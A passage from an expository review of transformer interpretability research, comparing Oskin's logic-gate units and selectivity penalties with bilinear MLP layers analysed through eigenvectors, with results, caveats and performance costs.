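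The model learned to use the last word or two instead of keeping a permanent record. Training started with γ near 0.99, a half-life of about 69 tokens. By the end, the median half-life for the first type was 1.52 tokens, or γ of about 0.63, and no unit had a γ above 0.97.

Some of these units detect grammatical triggers, words that make a particular function word likely to follow:

| Trigger | Word it predicts | Example |
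|---|---|---|
| Comparatives, such as "more" | than | rather than |
| Passive participles, such as "made" | by | made by |
| Verbs of motion or change | into | turning them into |
| "Neither" and "either" | nor, or | neither quick nor |

The comparative unit responds to its trigger words, "more" and "less", on which its M averages 0.55 to 0.64. On "than", the word it predicts, M averages only 0.05.

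Oskin argues that the short memory carries the signal from the trigger to the predicted word. The memory matters only when another word comes between them. In "turning them into", M is 0.84 at "turning". If M is close to 0 at "them", where the model has to predict "into", the memory there is 0.84 × 0.63 = 0.53. In "rather than", the model predicts "than" while it is still at "rather", so it needs no memory.

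With these units and a learned scaling factor in each layer, the model scored 81.0% on BLiMP after both one and two passes. This is slightly above the baseline after one pass, and it narrows the gap to the baseline after two passes from 3.3 points to 1.3. Oskin has not yet checked whether the gains come from the kinds of sentence the first model got wrong.

Oskin estimates that a person could name about 2% of the network's parameters, or 4% excluding the GELU units. Most of the nameable feed-forward units are in the last few layers. Oskin acknowledges that the operands are often polysemantic, so even a unit that certainly computes "A and not B" may have no simple description.

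### Pressing the operands toward 0 and 1

*Legible-by-Construction* applies the same operations to attention and measures how many feed-forward operands are "selective". A selective operand is within 0.1 of 0 or 1 on more than half of all tokens and has a variance of at least 0.003 across tokens. After ordinary training, at most 1% of operands were selective. Adding a penalty for values near midway between 0 and 1 raised this to 25% in the best case.

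The penalty is the average of v(1 − v), where v is the operand's value. This equals μ(1 − μ) minus the variance of v, where μ is the average of v. The penalty doesn't distinguish a useful detector from a dead operand, one that is always 0. A useful detector that is 1 on a tenth of tokens and 0 on the rest has a penalty of 0.09 − 0.09 = 0, and a dead operand also has a penalty of 0. In one model, training left so many operands dead that only 2% remained selective.

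In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) added a penalty for operands whose variance falls below 0.003 and let each unit learn its own mixture of logic and GELU. These changes raised the selective share to 78%.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds because training now directly targets the threshold used for scoring. An operand that outputs 0 on 90% of tokens and 0.2 on the rest would pass, despite never coming close to 1. The mixtures also make the units less explicit. The average unit was 81% logic, and only a fifth of units were more than 90% logic, so "A and B" describes most of them only approximately. The model's perplexity on LAMBADA was 143, compared with 109 for the ordinary model in the earlier papers.

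Knowing a unit's operation may not explain much either. Given "It was the best of times, it was the", one of the models in *Legible-by-Construction* continued with "worst". A unit that promotes superlatives such as "greatest" and "best" contributed heavily to this prediction. It computes "A and not B", but both operands respond to determiners such as "the" and "a". Oskin does not know why this combination produces superlatives.

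Explanations of some single predictions became shorter. About 1,200 components contributed when an ordinary model predicted "than" after "The cat is much bigger", compared with about 31 in the model with 78% selective operands and about 15 after Oskin also discouraged units from being active together. Other predictions still involved hundreds of components, and abstract features remained spread over many units.

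All the language-model results in these three papers come from 125-million-parameter models, with one training run per setting. Oskin leaves open whether the results hold at a billion parameters or more.

### Bilinear layers

Like the last design in the parity table, a bilinear layer multiplies two weighted sums without a sigmoid. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) shows how to analyse the layer's weights with standard linear algebra.

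Each output of the layer is a sum of products of two inputs, and each product has a fixed coefficient. Mathematicians call such a sum a quadratic form. The coefficients form a symmetric table, which one can calculate from the weights without running the network. One can then rewrite the output as a sum of squares, each multiplied by a number called an eigenvalue. The direction in the input that goes into each square is an eigenvector. Two gates show the idea on bits:

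- XOR is (x1 − x2)², a single square.
- AND is ¼(x1 + x2)² − ¼(x1 − x2)², two squares with opposite signs.

If two such layers without biases give exactly the same outputs on bits, they must have the same table of coefficients, even if their weights differ. The ReLU networks that learned XOR in several ways have no such common form. But one layer multiplies only two inputs at a time, and three-bit parity needs a product of three. This is consistent with the parity results, in which one layer handled two bits and two layers handled four.

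Pearce and colleagues tested the method on a puzzle with a known answer. They trained a bilinear network to label an image "true" if it resembled either a hidden picture of a 1 or that picture's negative, and found one dominant eigenvector, which matched the hidden picture. A squared similarity score suits this rule because it is large for both the picture and its negative. In their digit classifiers, the leading eigenvectors were also similar from one training run to the next, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. But neither test compares bilinear layers with ReLU layers, so bilinear layers may learn circuits that are just as tangled but easier to analyse.

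In a small language model trained on children's stories, Pearce and colleagues found a feature that works much like an AND gate. It activates when a negation such as "not" coincides with features that make negative words more likely, and it then makes positive words more likely. Its two largest eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, have opposite signs, as in the formula for AND. They chose this example by hand. In models of up to 335 million parameters, two eigenvectors were enough to approximate most features with a correlation above 0.75 when the feature was active.

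Researchers cannot tell from the weights alone which features to analyse. In the language models, Pearce and colleagues found features with sparse autoencoders trained on the model's activity on text. Training an autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although the autoencoder's error barely changed. A poor set of features can therefore make a layer look more complicated than it is. Eigenvectors may also mix several meanings, because they must be at right angles to one another.

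In Oskin's logic units, the operation is known in advance, but a reader still has to find out what the operands mean and whether B has any effect. A bilinear layer gives the exact effect of every pair of inputs on a chosen output, but the reader has to know which output to choose and what the inputs mean. Oskin considers the lack of an explicit NOT a weakness of bilinear layers. Biases can supply one, since x1·(1 − x2) is also a product of two weighted sums, but Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their models.

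The evidence about lost performance is stronger for bilinear layers. With equal training data, a small bilinear model had a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for one using SwiGLU, a gated design common in large models. With equal training time, the losses were nearly the same. Pearce and colleagues also converted TinyLlama, an existing 1.1-billion-parameter model, to bilinear layers by gradually removing the nonlinearity from its gates. Its loss rose by about 0.05, and the gap was still shrinking when training stopped. They did not test whether the converted model was easier to read.
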